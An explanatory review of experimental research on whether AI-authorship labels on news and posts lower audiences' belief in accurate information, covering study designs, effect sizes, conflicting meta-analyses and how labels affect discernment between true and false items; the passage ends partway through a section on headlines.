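# Does disclosing AI authorship reduce the credibility of accurate information?

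## What AI disclosure is and how credibility is measured

AI disclosure is the practice of telling an audience, by a label, a byline or a note, that artificial intelligence helped make a piece of content, such as a news story, a photograph, a health leaflet or a broadcast. The practice spread after generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound on request) reached the public in late 2022, and several governments now require it for some kinds of content. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, describe its purpose as helping audiences identify misinformation by prompting them to look at content more critically.

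Some people also believe a true item less once they learn that AI helped make it. The disclosure penalty is the drop in belief or trust caused by disclosure alone, when the content stays the same. It matters most to defenders of accurate information, meaning the newsrooms, fact-checkers, health agencies and election officials who try to spread accurate information or correct falsehoods. They may want to use AI tools openly without losing their audience. Whether they can depends on how large the penalty is and whether it affects the single item, the organisation behind it, or the audience's ability to tell true from false.

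### Who made it, what people hear about it, and whether it is true

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs until June. A reporter or a language model may have written the story. The newspaper may credit AI, credit a reporter, or print no credit. The story may be true or false. Any combination of authorship, label and accuracy is possible, including a reporter's true story mistakenly labeled as AI-written and a model's false story credited to a reporter.

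To isolate the effect of an AI label on belief, a researcher has to show two groups the same text and change only the label. Suppose she instead shows one group a reporter's story without a label and the other a ChatGPT version with a label, and the second group believes the story less. The label may be the cause, but so may the flatter prose of the ChatGPT version. If ChatGPT also wrote "July" instead of "June", readers who know the facts may have noticed the mistake.

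In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For a random half of the participants, the page ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon. The other half saw otherwise identical pages without the sentence or icon.

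To test whether an AI label helps people catch falsehoods, Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Four were accurate and four misleading, and the survey software randomly decided whether each one carried the label. GPT-4 wrote every post, so authorship stayed constant while accuracy and labelling varied separately. This design gives no information about posts written by people.

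To learn whether the actual maker matters, researchers have to vary the maker and the label separately, so some labels will be wrong. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) did this with portraits in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces with no label, with "Made with AI" or with "Made by a human", and recorded brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses did not clearly differ between AI-generated and real faces, but they did vary with the label. The sample was small and the study tested faces rather than news, but the result fits the idea that people rely on what they are told about an item's origin when they can't check it themselves.

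The "Made by a human" condition also shows why the baseline matters. Readers have to guess who wrote an item when it has no label, but not when it has a reporter's byline. An experiment that compares an AI label with a human byline therefore measures any distrust of AI together with any extra trust in named people. Comparing an AI label with an unlabelled copy is closer to a publisher's choice of whether to add a notice.

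People may not notice or remember a disclosure. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Participants were poor at recalling afterwards where the picture had come from. An experiment that finds no credibility penalty may therefore have tested a label that many participants overlooked. To avoid this, some researchers make the notice hard to miss. Lin and Zhang printed theirs in red above the post, and other teams instruct participants to read the notice first. This tests the effect of knowing about AI involvement more cleanly, but people scrolling through a real feed may pay the notice much less attention.

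### Forms of disclosure

The most familiar form of AI disclosure is the platform tag, a short label that a social media company displays beside a post. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Meta uses "AI Info" with details that expand on request, YouTube uses "Altered or synthetic content", and TikTok has one tag for "AI-generated" and another for content that the creator has labelled. Platforms apply such tags when the person posting declares the use of AI or when the company detects it. LinkedIn relies on Content Credentials, a record of origin stored in the file. Tags also differ in purpose. Process labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while harm labels, such as "Misleading", warn that it may deceive.

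Publishers apply bylines and editor's notes themselves. A byline names AI as author or co-author where a reporter's name would normally appear. An editor's note is a sentence or paragraph above or below the text. Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026), on the trade site The Media Copilot, uses both. Its byline is "The Copilot", which the site describes as a generative AI writer. According to a closing note, editors revise what the AI drafts, and the caption under the illustration credits ChatGPT.

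Editor's notes vary because no standard governs them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, adapted two kinds from practice at the Mirror in Britain and the Danish broadcaster DR. The short kind was a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed kind listed the steps that used AI, confirmed that a human editor had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors. In research for Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, ten newsrooms wrote their own notes, which differed in length, style and placement. Their uses of AI ranged from summaries and translation to coding and podcasts, so "made with AI" covers very different amounts of machine work.

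A spoken notice on radio, television or a podcast tells the audience that a voice, a script or the presenter is synthetic. Anyone who tunes in late will miss it unless the station repeats it or adds a caption. A notice after the fact comes once people have read or heard the item. In the bridge example, the newspaper might add a line a week later admitting that ChatGPT drafted the story. By then readers have formed a belief, so an experiment on late notices measures how far people revise a judgement, and its results may differ from those of a study in which the label came first.

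A disclosure can cover a whole outlet or only part of one item. Readers in Prajod's (2026) *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* proposed a single statement of AI policy for the whole outlet, a button that opens the details on request, a trust stamp like those on organic food, and a "No AI used" label. With pictures, AI may have altered only one part. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), reviewing research on labels, finds that less is known about how to tie a disclosure to the part that AI changed.

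AI labels are now common, though most people do not notice one in a given week. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that on average 24% of respondents in nine countries had seen a label in the past week noting that content was made with AI. In the same period, 20%, possibly including some of the same people, had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. The figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's summary of the report (2026).

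The 24% figure reflects only labels that people remember seeing. Recall was poor in the experiment by Adena and colleagues, which suggests that publishers and platforms display more labels than people report. People who notice a label are often wary of what it describes. Abu-Fadel reports that in the same survey, only 12% were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 19% when humans provided some oversight.

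### The questions researchers ask

Message credibility is how accurate or believable people judge a particular message to be. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the message. Lin and Zhang asked one question after each post, with answers from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 5 ("extremely reliable"), partly to avoid tiring participants, who had eight posts to rate. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), a study of misleading news images, used four questions on a five-point scale: whether the post was credible, was accurate, reflected reality and contained falsehoods. The researchers reversed the scores on the last question before combining them. Several questions give a steadier measure than one, and a reversed question helps researchers spot participants who give the same answer every time.

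Source credibility is how trustworthy and competent people judge the author or organisation behind an item to be. Prajod and colleagues asked 40 readers to rate from 1 to 5 how fair, how unbiased and how accurate the reporting was. Readers rated both each article and the outlet, so the researchers could see whether a loss of trust stopped at the article or reached the publisher. The outlet was fictional and had no reputation, so the results might differ for a newspaper with loyal readers.

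The same team also recorded whether readers spent a token to see an article's source, which the researchers took as a sign of lower trust, and whether they chose to subscribe to the outlet. These decisions are a useful check on questionnaires, since a person may rate an article politely and still decline to subscribe. But they also have causes other than trust. In interviews, readers said they mostly checked sources because the topic interested them.

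Both kinds of credibility differ from persuasion, which is a change in attitude or behaviour. A reader may accept that the council voted to close the bridge and still think the closure a bad idea. A finding that a label left opinions on a policy unchanged therefore does not show whether it lowered belief in the facts. Lin and Zhang criticise earlier research on science communication for measuring persuasion and neglecting credibility.

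Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, and researchers compute it from ratings of both kinds of item:

discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

Suppose people rate true stories at 3.8 on average and false ones at 2.4 on a five-point scale. Their discernment, the difference between the two averages, is 1.4. If an AI label lowers both averages by 0.3, discernment is still 1.4, although the true stories have lost credibility on average. If the label lowers only the average for false stories by 0.3, discernment rises to 1.7, and if it lowers only the average for true ones, discernment falls to 1.1. Because discernment can stay the same when true stories lose credibility, studies also need to report the averages for true and false stories.

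Subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones is meant to separate good judgement from general trust or suspicion. As *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) explains, participants cannot raise their score by rating every claim as accurate. The unit varies between studies. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) subtracted the share of false headlines that participants believed from the share of true headlines they believed, so someone who believed seven of ten true headlines and three of ten false ones would score 40 percentage points.

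The choice of posts also matters. Lin and Zhang used a pretest to select accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and misleading posts that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. The two sets of posts therefore already differed widely in perceived credibility, and the same label might have a different effect on falsehoods that are harder to spot.

### Reading an effect size

Most experiments on labels report the difference between two average ratings in scale points. Wang and colleagues found that the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so the effect is 0.163/4, or 4.1% of the range. Dividing by 5, a common mistake, would give 3.3%.

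The same step makes it possible to compare results from different scales. Wang and colleagues also measured interest in the policy, on a four-point scale. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested whether a briefing on misinformation strategies changed belief in false claims, measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Drop in points | Range of the scale | Share of the range |
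|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of a labelled article (Wang and colleagues) | 0.163 | 4 | 4.1% |
| Interest in the policy it described (Wang and colleagues) | 0.096 | 3 | 3.2% |
| Belief in false claims after a briefing (*A misinformation playbook*) | 0.23 | 6 | 3.8% |

An average drop of 4.1% of the range doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The average would fall by 0.163 points if about one reader in six rated the article a full point lower and the rest did not move, or if every reader became very slightly more doubtful. Discernment scores are differences between ratings, so on a five-point scale they can run from −4 to +4, and a percentage of their range is calculated out of 8.

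Researchers also express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the ratings of an article have a standard deviation of 1 point, a fall of 0.163 points is 0.16 standard deviations, but if the standard deviation is 0.8, the same fall is 0.20. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that ask different questions, but the same shift can look bigger in a group whose ratings vary less.

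Researchers usually report the uncertainty in an estimate as a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the drop of 0.23 points in belief in false claims, the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.45, so the true effect might be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Larger samples narrow the interval. With 3,861 participants, Wang and colleagues could detect a shift of a few per cent of the scale's range. A laboratory study with 40 readers will usually miss an effect of that size, so finding no penalty in such a study is weak evidence that none exists.

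## How much a label lowers belief in accurate text

In the largest experiments on written news, an AI label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 2 to 5% of the rating scale, about as much for true stories as for false ones. The effect is small, and some researchers doubt that it is consistent. The dispute comes partly from how teams convert their scales into percentages and partly from the small size of many studies.

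### From robot journalism to ChatGPT

Researchers were testing machine bylines years before ChatGPT. The Associated Press and other publishers already used software to turn financial or sports data into short reports, a practice known as automated or robot journalism. Scholars had reason to think readers might trust a program more because they saw it as free of motives and emotions, or less because they saw it as a poor substitute for a reporter.

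Early results were mixed. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) cites a 2020 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by Graefe and Bohlken, in which people found human-written news much more readable than computer-written news and slightly better, but no more credible. When experimenters changed only the stated author, readers slightly preferred the human byline. In a 2014 Dutch experiment by van der Kaa and Krahmer, journalists gave better ratings to articles credited to a human, while other readers tended to favour those credited to a computer.

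*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 4,034 Americans, with sample sizes and main analyses preregistered. Participants saw real headlines about Covid-19, each with a photograph, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 4. The fact-checking site Snopes had judged half of the headlines true and half false. A tag credited each headline to a human reporter or an AI reporter, and the instructions explained that AI reporters work with "limited to no human intervention".

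In the first experiment, 3,029 people each saw only one kind of tag. Headlines with the AI tag scored 0.076 points lower, and the drop appeared for 41 of the 42 headlines. In the second, 1,005 people saw both tags in the same session, and the gap grew to 0.145 points and appeared for all 20 headlines. For true headlines, the drop was 0.068 points in the first experiment and 0.140 in the second. The gap was probably larger in the second because readers who see human and AI tags side by side have a reason to compare them. A social media feed is more like the second experiment than the first.

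These figures come from a comparison with a human byline, so they include any extra trust in human reporters. They also depend on readers expecting news to come from people. Longoni and colleagues suggest that disclosure could have a different effect if the public came to treat AI as the default author. In the first experiment, 22% of participants admitted to answering at random at some point and 18% misremembered which kind of reporter they had seen, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

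At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they trusted the kind of reporter they had seen to write accurate headlines. AI reporters scored 2.57 on a five-point scale and human reporters 3.30, a gap of 18% of the range. People therefore expressed far more distrust of AI reporters in general than they showed when judging particular headlines. Longoni and colleagues also looked for groups that reacted more strongly, by age, politics, religiosity and other traits, but found none.

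### Full articles and lists of sources

Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested whole articles, which give readers more to judge than a headline and a label do. An AI system from the start-up HeyWire AI had written the articles. They gave one story each to 1,483 Americans recruited from Prolific, an online panel of volunteers. The stories covered the release of the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS group of countries, and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son. The byline named an invented news organisation, "Intelligent Press". Participants saw a label above the text disclosing the use of AI, a list of links at the end to the news reports the system had drawn on, both, or neither.

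The label lowered trust in the organisation from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It hardly changed ratings of the article's accuracy, which averaged 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it on a four-point scale, and fairness ratings did not clearly differ either. Readers seem to have treated the label as information about the publisher more than about the story.

The AI label lowered trust mainly among readers who did not see the list of sources, and made little difference among those who did. The list did not clearly raise trust on its own (5.8 with it and 5.6 without), so it helped mainly by offsetting the label. Toff and Simon think that people who do not know an outlet rely on shortcuts to judge it. On this view, a label alone leaves them to guess how the outlet works, and links to familiar reporting reassure them. Any newsroom could add such a list at little cost, but the evidence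 comes from one experiment with roughly 370 people in each combination of label and list.

The label lowered trust most among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. It made no difference among people who did not trust news at all. A newspaper that uses the label therefore risks losing the readers who believe it now. However, the estimate for the most trusting readers is uncertain because only 1.8% of the sample, about 27 people, said they trusted the news completely. The result depends heavily on the 39% who trusted it "somewhat".

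Two features of the design probably made the penalty look smaller. The name "Intelligent Press" hints at AI, and 18.6% of commenters who had seen no label mentioned AI anyway. The outlet was also unknown, so it had no reputation for a label to damage. More than 80% of participants wanted news organisations to tell readers when they use AI. Toff and Simon call this a dilemma, because audiences ask for disclosure and then give lower ratings to the outlets that provide it.

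### Correct, missing and mistaken labels

On a real platform, some AI text will go unlabelled and some human text will be labelled by mistake. Altay and Gilardi included both kinds of error in their first experiment, which they ran in the United States from 31 August to 4 September 2023 with 1,976 participants from Prolific. Participants saw 16 news stories laid out as Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. For each story, they saw either the original headline or ChatGPT's version of it. Half of the participants rated accuracy from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and the other half rated how likely they would be to share the post.

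The researchers divided participants among five conditions:

- In the control condition, no headline had a label.
- With correct labels, all eight AI headlines had the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".
- With missing labels, only four of the eight AI headlines had it.
- With noisy labels, four AI headlines and four human headlines had it.
- With "False" labels, every false headline had a label marking it as false, and no headline had an AI label.

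Correct labels lowered the perceived accuracy of AI headlines by 0.21 points compared with the control condition (95% interval 0.08 to 0.33). Willingness to share fell by 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. It was already low, which left little room for a drop, and 6.7% of people said they were extremely unlikely to share any of the 16 headlines.

The penalty persisted when labels were unreliable. With accuracy and sharing ratings combined, labelled AI headlines scored 0.14 points below unlabelled ones in the missing-label condition and 0.20 points below in the noisy-label condition. Human headlines mislabelled as AI scored 0.12 to 0.20 points lower, depending on which unlabelled human headlines they were compared with. Accurate human reporting wrongly labelled as AI would therefore probably lose about as much belief as correctly labelled AI text. The loss was similar for true and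 false headlines, although mislabelled human headlines tended to lose somewhat more when they were true.

The "False" labels, included as a benchmark, lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points, nearly three times the effect of the AI label, so participants did not take "generated by AI" to mean "untrue". In the control condition, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. The AI label lowered a headline's rating by about a sixth of that gap.

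In the control condition, where headlines had no labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. Labelling lowered ratings by almost as much, 0.21 points. On these averages, a ChatGPT headline would be rated about as accurate as the human original if the publisher disclosed its use, and slightly more accurate if the publisher didn't. That gives publishers an incentive to stay silent, at least until someone finds out. The comparison pools true and false stories and uses a 2023 model, so the balance could be different with current systems.

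A second experiment, in March 2024, recruited 3,003 people from the United States and Britain. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.12 points, and the drop depended on how much of the work people thought AI had done.

### A national sample

Panels such as Prolific consist of people who volunteer for surveys, and they tend to be younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the public. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in mid-2024 by using Public Voice, a British panel that recruits people aged 16 or over from a random sample of postal addresses, and by weighting the answers to match the population. They found that the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points. This is the best available estimate for a whole country.

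The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, with each participant randomly assigned to one of eight groups. The article on universal basic income either had the ChatGPT notice or did not, and was either one-sided ("A Brighter Future for All in the UK") or balanced, with critics as well as advocates. Some participants first read a short introduction to generative AI, which explained that such tools produce human-like writing and that online news media had begun to use them. After reading the article, participants rated their confidence in the accuracy of the information, from "no confidence" to "high confidence".

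The one-sided version of the article scored 0.101 points lower for accuracy than the balanced one. Adding a line that credited ChatGPT lowered belief more than this slant did.

The penalty also depended on the introduction. The table gives average accuracy ratings relative to people who read neither the introduction nor the notice.

| Before the article | No AI notice | AI notice | Effect of the notice |
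|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 0 | −0.243 | −0.243 |
| Introduction to generative AI | −0.053 | −0.136 | −0.083 |

Wang and colleagues expected that reminding people of AI would increase the label's penalty, but it removed about two thirds of it. The remaining loss was 0.083 points. The interval calculated from their standard errors runs from about 0.18 below zero to slightly above it, so the penalty among people who read the introduction may be close to nothing. The team's explanation is that a neutral description made AI-written news seem normal and the notice less surprising. Public familiarity was low at the time, when 53% of those asked had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or did not know.

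If that explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as people get used to AI in the news, and a short standing explanation of how a newsroom uses AI might already help. But the evidence for the difference between the two rows is much weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. The interval around the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.30 points, and the team tested many other interactions. Some of the narrowing may also have come from lower confidence in the unlabelled article rather than higher confidence in the labelled one. When the researchers repeated the analysis without population weights, the introduction clearly lowered confidence in the unlabelled article, by 0.116 points, perhaps because readers began to suspect AI there too.

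The label did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. It did lower interest in learning more, by 0.164 points on a four-point scale for the balanced article but only 0.024 for the one-sided one. The team had not planned that comparison, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would be a problem for public bodies, which usually try to write balanced articles.

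The main result has three limits. The study covered a single policy, so it cannot show how the penalty varies by subject. The notice named ChatGPT, so it may have measured opinions of that product as well as of AI. The one-sided article also made promises, such as an end to financial worry, that a sensible reader might doubt no matter who wrote them. The true headlines in the American experiments are therefore better evidence of how a label affects belief in established facts.

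### The penalties on one scale

These studies are hard to compare from their published percentages. Altay and Gilardi report that a "False" label lowered combined accuracy and sharing ratings by 9.33 percentage points. They calculated this by dividing the 0.56-point drop by 6, the number of possible answers, but the scale's range is 5, so the drop is actually 11.2%. They converted other teams' results the same way, dividing Longoni and colleagues' 0.076 points by 4 to get 1.9 percentage points.

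Longoni and colleagues report the same drop as "7.6pp" because they multiplied the raw difference by 100 without dividing by the scale's range. Another paper reports it as 1.9, and it amounts to 2.5% of the range. A newsroom that took the 7.6 figure literally would think the label lowered belief three times as much as it did.

The next table shows each drop in perceived accuracy as a share of the true range of its scale. The intervals come from published standard errors or intervals, except those for Toff and Simon, which are approximate because they are based on the spread of ratings and assume groups of equal size.

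| Experiment | Comparison | Drop in points | Range | Share of range | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of tag | AI or human reporter | 0.076 | 3 | 2.5% | 1.6 to 3.5% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both tags | AI or human reporter | 0.145 | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9 to 5.8% |
| Toff and Simon | Label or no label | 0.03 | 3 | 1.0% | −1.2 to 3.2% |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | Label or no label | 0.21 | 5 | 4.2% | 1.6 to 6.6% |
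| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | Label or no label | 0.12 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.8 to 4.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Label or no label | 0.163 | 4 | 4.1% | 2.4 to 5.8% |

An AI label lowered belief by 4.2% among American volunteers who judged ChatGPT headlines in 2023 and by 4.1% among a random sample of Britons who judged a news page in 2024. This agreement is good evidence that the penalty is real and does not depend on who joins online panels. It also suggests that readers treat an unlabelled item much like one with a human byline, since experiments with either baseline found similar penalties. Altay and Gilardi likewise conclude that people assume a human wrote a headline unless told otherwise.

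Only Toff and Simon report a null result, which contradicts the other findings less than it seems to. Their interval extends to a penalty of about 3%, so their data are compatible with a penalty of 2% but not 4%. The label may have mattered less because their participants had a whole article to judge. That cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues' participants also read an article, although a shorter and more promotional one.

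The effects are small by conventional standards. Longoni and colleagues' two results are 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. The penalty in the British study is about 0.18 standard deviations, based on a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for individual ratings, which is implied by the study's standard errors.

People's stated opinions suggest a much larger drop in belief than their ratings show. Toff and Simon cite a 2023 Swiss survey in which 29.1% were willing to read news generated entirely by AI, against 84.3% for news made without AI. They also cite an American poll in which 78% thought AI-written news articles would be a bad thing. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62.3% of participants expected the labels to make them see the headlines as less accurate, but actual ratings fell by only about 4% of the scale. Editors who rely on surveys are likely to overestimate how much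 a label lowers belief, at least for a single item.

### Why reviews of the same research disagree

Three teams have reviewed the wider literature and reached different conclusions. Wang and Huang (2024) reviewed 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* and found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news more generally. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies in a meta-analysis in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. They found that source and message credibility were both lower for AI-labelled news than for human-labelled news, by a small but statistically significant amount.

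Liçenji and Hoxha (2026), writing in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that there was no consistent "AI penalty". They searched two large databases in February 2026, screened 290 records and kept 47 studies. Most of the results they could extract showed no difference between news credited to AI and news credited to people. The effects that did appear usually depended on the topic, the reader's prior trust, the outlet, or whether the notice mentioned human oversight.

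The two meta-analyses pooled their results by calculating an average effect that gave more weight to more precise studies. Liçenji and Hoxha instead described the pattern of results in words, which comes close to vote-counting, or tallying how many studies found an effect and how many did not. Pooling and vote-counting can give opposite answers about the same small effect.

Suppose a label really does lower credibility by 0.15 standard deviations, and a researcher tests it with 100 people in each of two groups. The standard error of her estimate, a measure of how far it will typically stray from the truth by chance, is

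√(2/100) ≈ 0.14

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, her estimate must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or 0.28. That is almost twice the true effect, so her result will be significant only if chance pushes her estimate far above the true effect. This happens in about 18% of such studies. If 30 teams each run one, five or six will report a penalty and the other 24 or 25 will report no difference, so a reviewer who counts results will conclude that most studies found no effect.

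If someone instead averages all 30 estimates, the standard error falls to 0.14/√30, or about 0.026, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.20. The same data now show a clear penalty. Both calculations are correct, but the vote-counter mistook a failure to detect the penalty for evidence that there was none.

The direction of the studies' results is a better guide than their statistical significance to whether labels have a small effect. If labels had no effect, about half of the 30 studies would find slightly lower ratings with the label and half slightly higher. With a true effect of 0.15, about 26 would find lower ratings, whether or not the difference was significant. A review could therefore distinguish a small effect from none by recording the direction of every result, even without pooling.

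Pooling can overstate the penalty, because journals and authors are more likely to publish a significant result than a null one. An average can also hide real variation. The label might lower ratings by 8% of the scale when people imagine full automation and not at all when they see a list of sources, and the mean would describe neither case. The evidence supports Liçenji and Hoxha on this point, because the source list in Toff and Simon's experiment and the short introduction in Wang and colleagues' both changed the size of the penalty.

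The large preregistered experiments support the pooled result of a small average penalty. Nearly all of them found a drop in perceived accuracy, several had enough participants to detect a shift of 3 or 4%, and their designs did not depend on getting a particular result. The claim that no consistent penalty exists is best read as meaning that the penalty varies between situations, and the experiments support that too.

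Unlike the meta-analyses, Liçenji and Hoxha also separate cues about provenance (who or what appears as the author) from cues that disclose the use of AI. Only 10 of their 47 studies tested disclosure, and most of those found no effect or an effect that depended on conditions. Kim and colleagues used human labels as their baseline, so a publisher deciding whether to add a notice will learn more from the three comparisons with unlabelled text, by Wang and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi, and Toff and Simon.

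The meta-analyses also conflict on whether the label has a more negative effect on text that a person actually wrote. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty for human-written articles. Wang and Huang found a more negative effect for machine-written articles, but on general evaluations of the news, not on credibility. They also published in early 2024, so they worked mostly with older kinds of automated text, which may have been easier to dislike.

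Both findings come from comparing studies that also differed in topic, country and wording. Altay and Gilardi compared human and AI headlines within a single experiment, with everything else kept the same, and found no difference. That is the stronger design, and the result suggests that neither pattern is reliable.

### Political news and other news

Editors often assume that readers will accept AI in sports reports but reject it in political coverage, and surveys support this. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which 73.7% of respondents preferred human journalists for current affairs and politics, compared with 31.2% for sport. To test whether the same divide affects how people judge a labelled item, the team ran an experiment in the Netherlands with one political and one non-political headline. The political headline reported that immigration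 had risen, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and the other reported a private donation to the national museum. A highlighted line credited either a human journalist or artificial intelligence, and no outlet appeared on the page.

After the researchers removed careless answers and outliers, 207 people remained. Those who saw the AI credit rated the source as less credible, and the topic made no detectable difference. Judging from the statistics, the gap was roughly a third of a point on a seven-point scale, or 5 to 6% of the range. The page named no outlet, so "the source" could only mean the credited author. The result shows that people trust AI less than a journalist as an author, but not whether the label lowers trust in a newspaper.

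The topic did matter for sharing. The AI credit made people less willing to share or discuss the immigration headline but had no such effect on the museum one. Morosoli and colleagues suggest that people worry about harming their reputation by sharing political news that turns out to be wrong, though their experiment could not test this.

All of these results call for caution. The study had about 100 people for each kind of credit, the same size as the one in the worked example above, and a significant result from a study that small tends to overstate the effect. Also, only about 44% of the participants shown the AI credit could say afterwards that a human had not written the article, and about a quarter thought that one had. Finally, each topic had only one headline, so any difference between the topics might come from those two stories rather than from politics in general.

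Other evidence on topics is thin and inconsistent. Wang and Huang found that machine authorship lowered evaluations of socio-political news more than those of environmental news. Kim and colleagues expected a larger penalty for value-laden subjects and saw a trend in that direction that was not statistically significant. Toff and Simon found little difference among their stories about *Barbie*, the BRICS summit and Hunter Biden, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

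Small samples explain much of this confusion. To learn whether a label hurts political news more than other news, a researcher has to estimate the penalty separately for each topic and compare the two estimates. The standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall penalty, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many people. For an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, an 80% chance of detection takes about 1,400 participants for the overall penalty and about 5,600 for the difference between topics. Neither Morosoli and colleagues nor Toff and Simon had close to 5,600 participants.

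The large experiments mostly used contested subjects. Longoni and colleagues tested only Covid-19 news, at a time when many Americans were arguing about it, and Wang and colleagues tested one disputed welfare policy. Health agencies and election officials work on similar subjects, so the estimates of 2 to 5% fit their work reasonably well. The experiments included little that resembles a routine local report, such as the closure of the Mill Street bridge, beyond items about a museum donation and a film release.

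## Whether the label helps readers tell true from false

The European Union wants AI labels partly to protect elections and public debate from AI-made disinformation, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study of labelled images. For that to work, labels have to make people examine labelled items more closely and reject the false ones. If labels only make people more doubtful, they will also believe true items less. Either effect could explain why labelled items were rated 2 to 5% lower in the news experiments.

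Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) measured care and doubt separately in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults on teaching people about generative AI. They measured care as truth discrimination, also called discernment, and doubt as deception bias, a general tendency to suspect deceit.

If a label makes readers more careful, it should reduce their belief in false items more than in true ones. If it only makes them more doubtful, it should reduce belief in both about equally. Belief in true items could also fall more, if only because readers hardly believed the false ones to begin with.

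### A feed of 100 posts

Suppose a reader sees 100 posts made with AI, of which 90 are true and 10 are false. Her starting rates are those of the average participant in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, a study in 27 European countries. Participants rated 57% of real headlines and 34% of fake ones as mostly or completely real. At those rates, she believes 51.3 of the true posts and rejects 6.6 of the false ones, judging 57.9 posts correctly. Her discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 57 − 34 = 23 percentage points.

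The table shows what happens if the platform labels all 100 posts and the label lowers her belief by different amounts.

| Effect of the label | True posts believed | False posts believed | Discernment | Posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 57% | 34% | 23 points | 57.9 |
| Equal loss | 53% | 30% | 23 points | 54.7 |
| Larger loss on false posts | 53% | 22% | 31 points | 55.5 |
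| Larger loss on true posts | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 47.5 |

If her belief in true and false posts falls by the same four points, her discernment does not change, but she gets 3.2 more posts wrong. She stops believing 3.6 true posts and 0.4 false ones. Discernment does not reflect this because it weights the two averages equally, while her feed has nine true posts for every false one.

A label can improve discernment and still leave a reader worse informed. If it lowers her belief in true posts by 4 points and in false posts by 12, her discernment rises by a third. But she judges fewer posts correctly than she did without the label, because her feed has nine true posts for every false one. To break even, the label would have to lower her belief in false posts by 36 points. That is impossible, because she believed only 34% of them to begin with.

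Whether the label helps depends on how many of the labelled posts are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the label lowers belief in true and false posts equally, it makes beliefs more accurate only when more than half of the labelled posts are false, as may be the case on a page full of fabricated celebrity stories. When a newsroom labels its own checked reporting, nearly all of the labelled posts should be true, so the same loss of belief would make readers less accurate. Believing in a fake cancer cure can do more harm than doubting a true report about a bridge, and if each false belief did more than nine times as much harm as each missed truth, the label would do more good than harm even with an equal loss. But missed truths can also do serious harm, for example when readers doubt a health agency's vaccine recommendation.

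### Headlines lose belief equally

The experiments with news headlines best fit the idea that the label lowers the credibility of true and false information equally. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the label lowered the ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so the 1.32-point gap between them stayed about the same.

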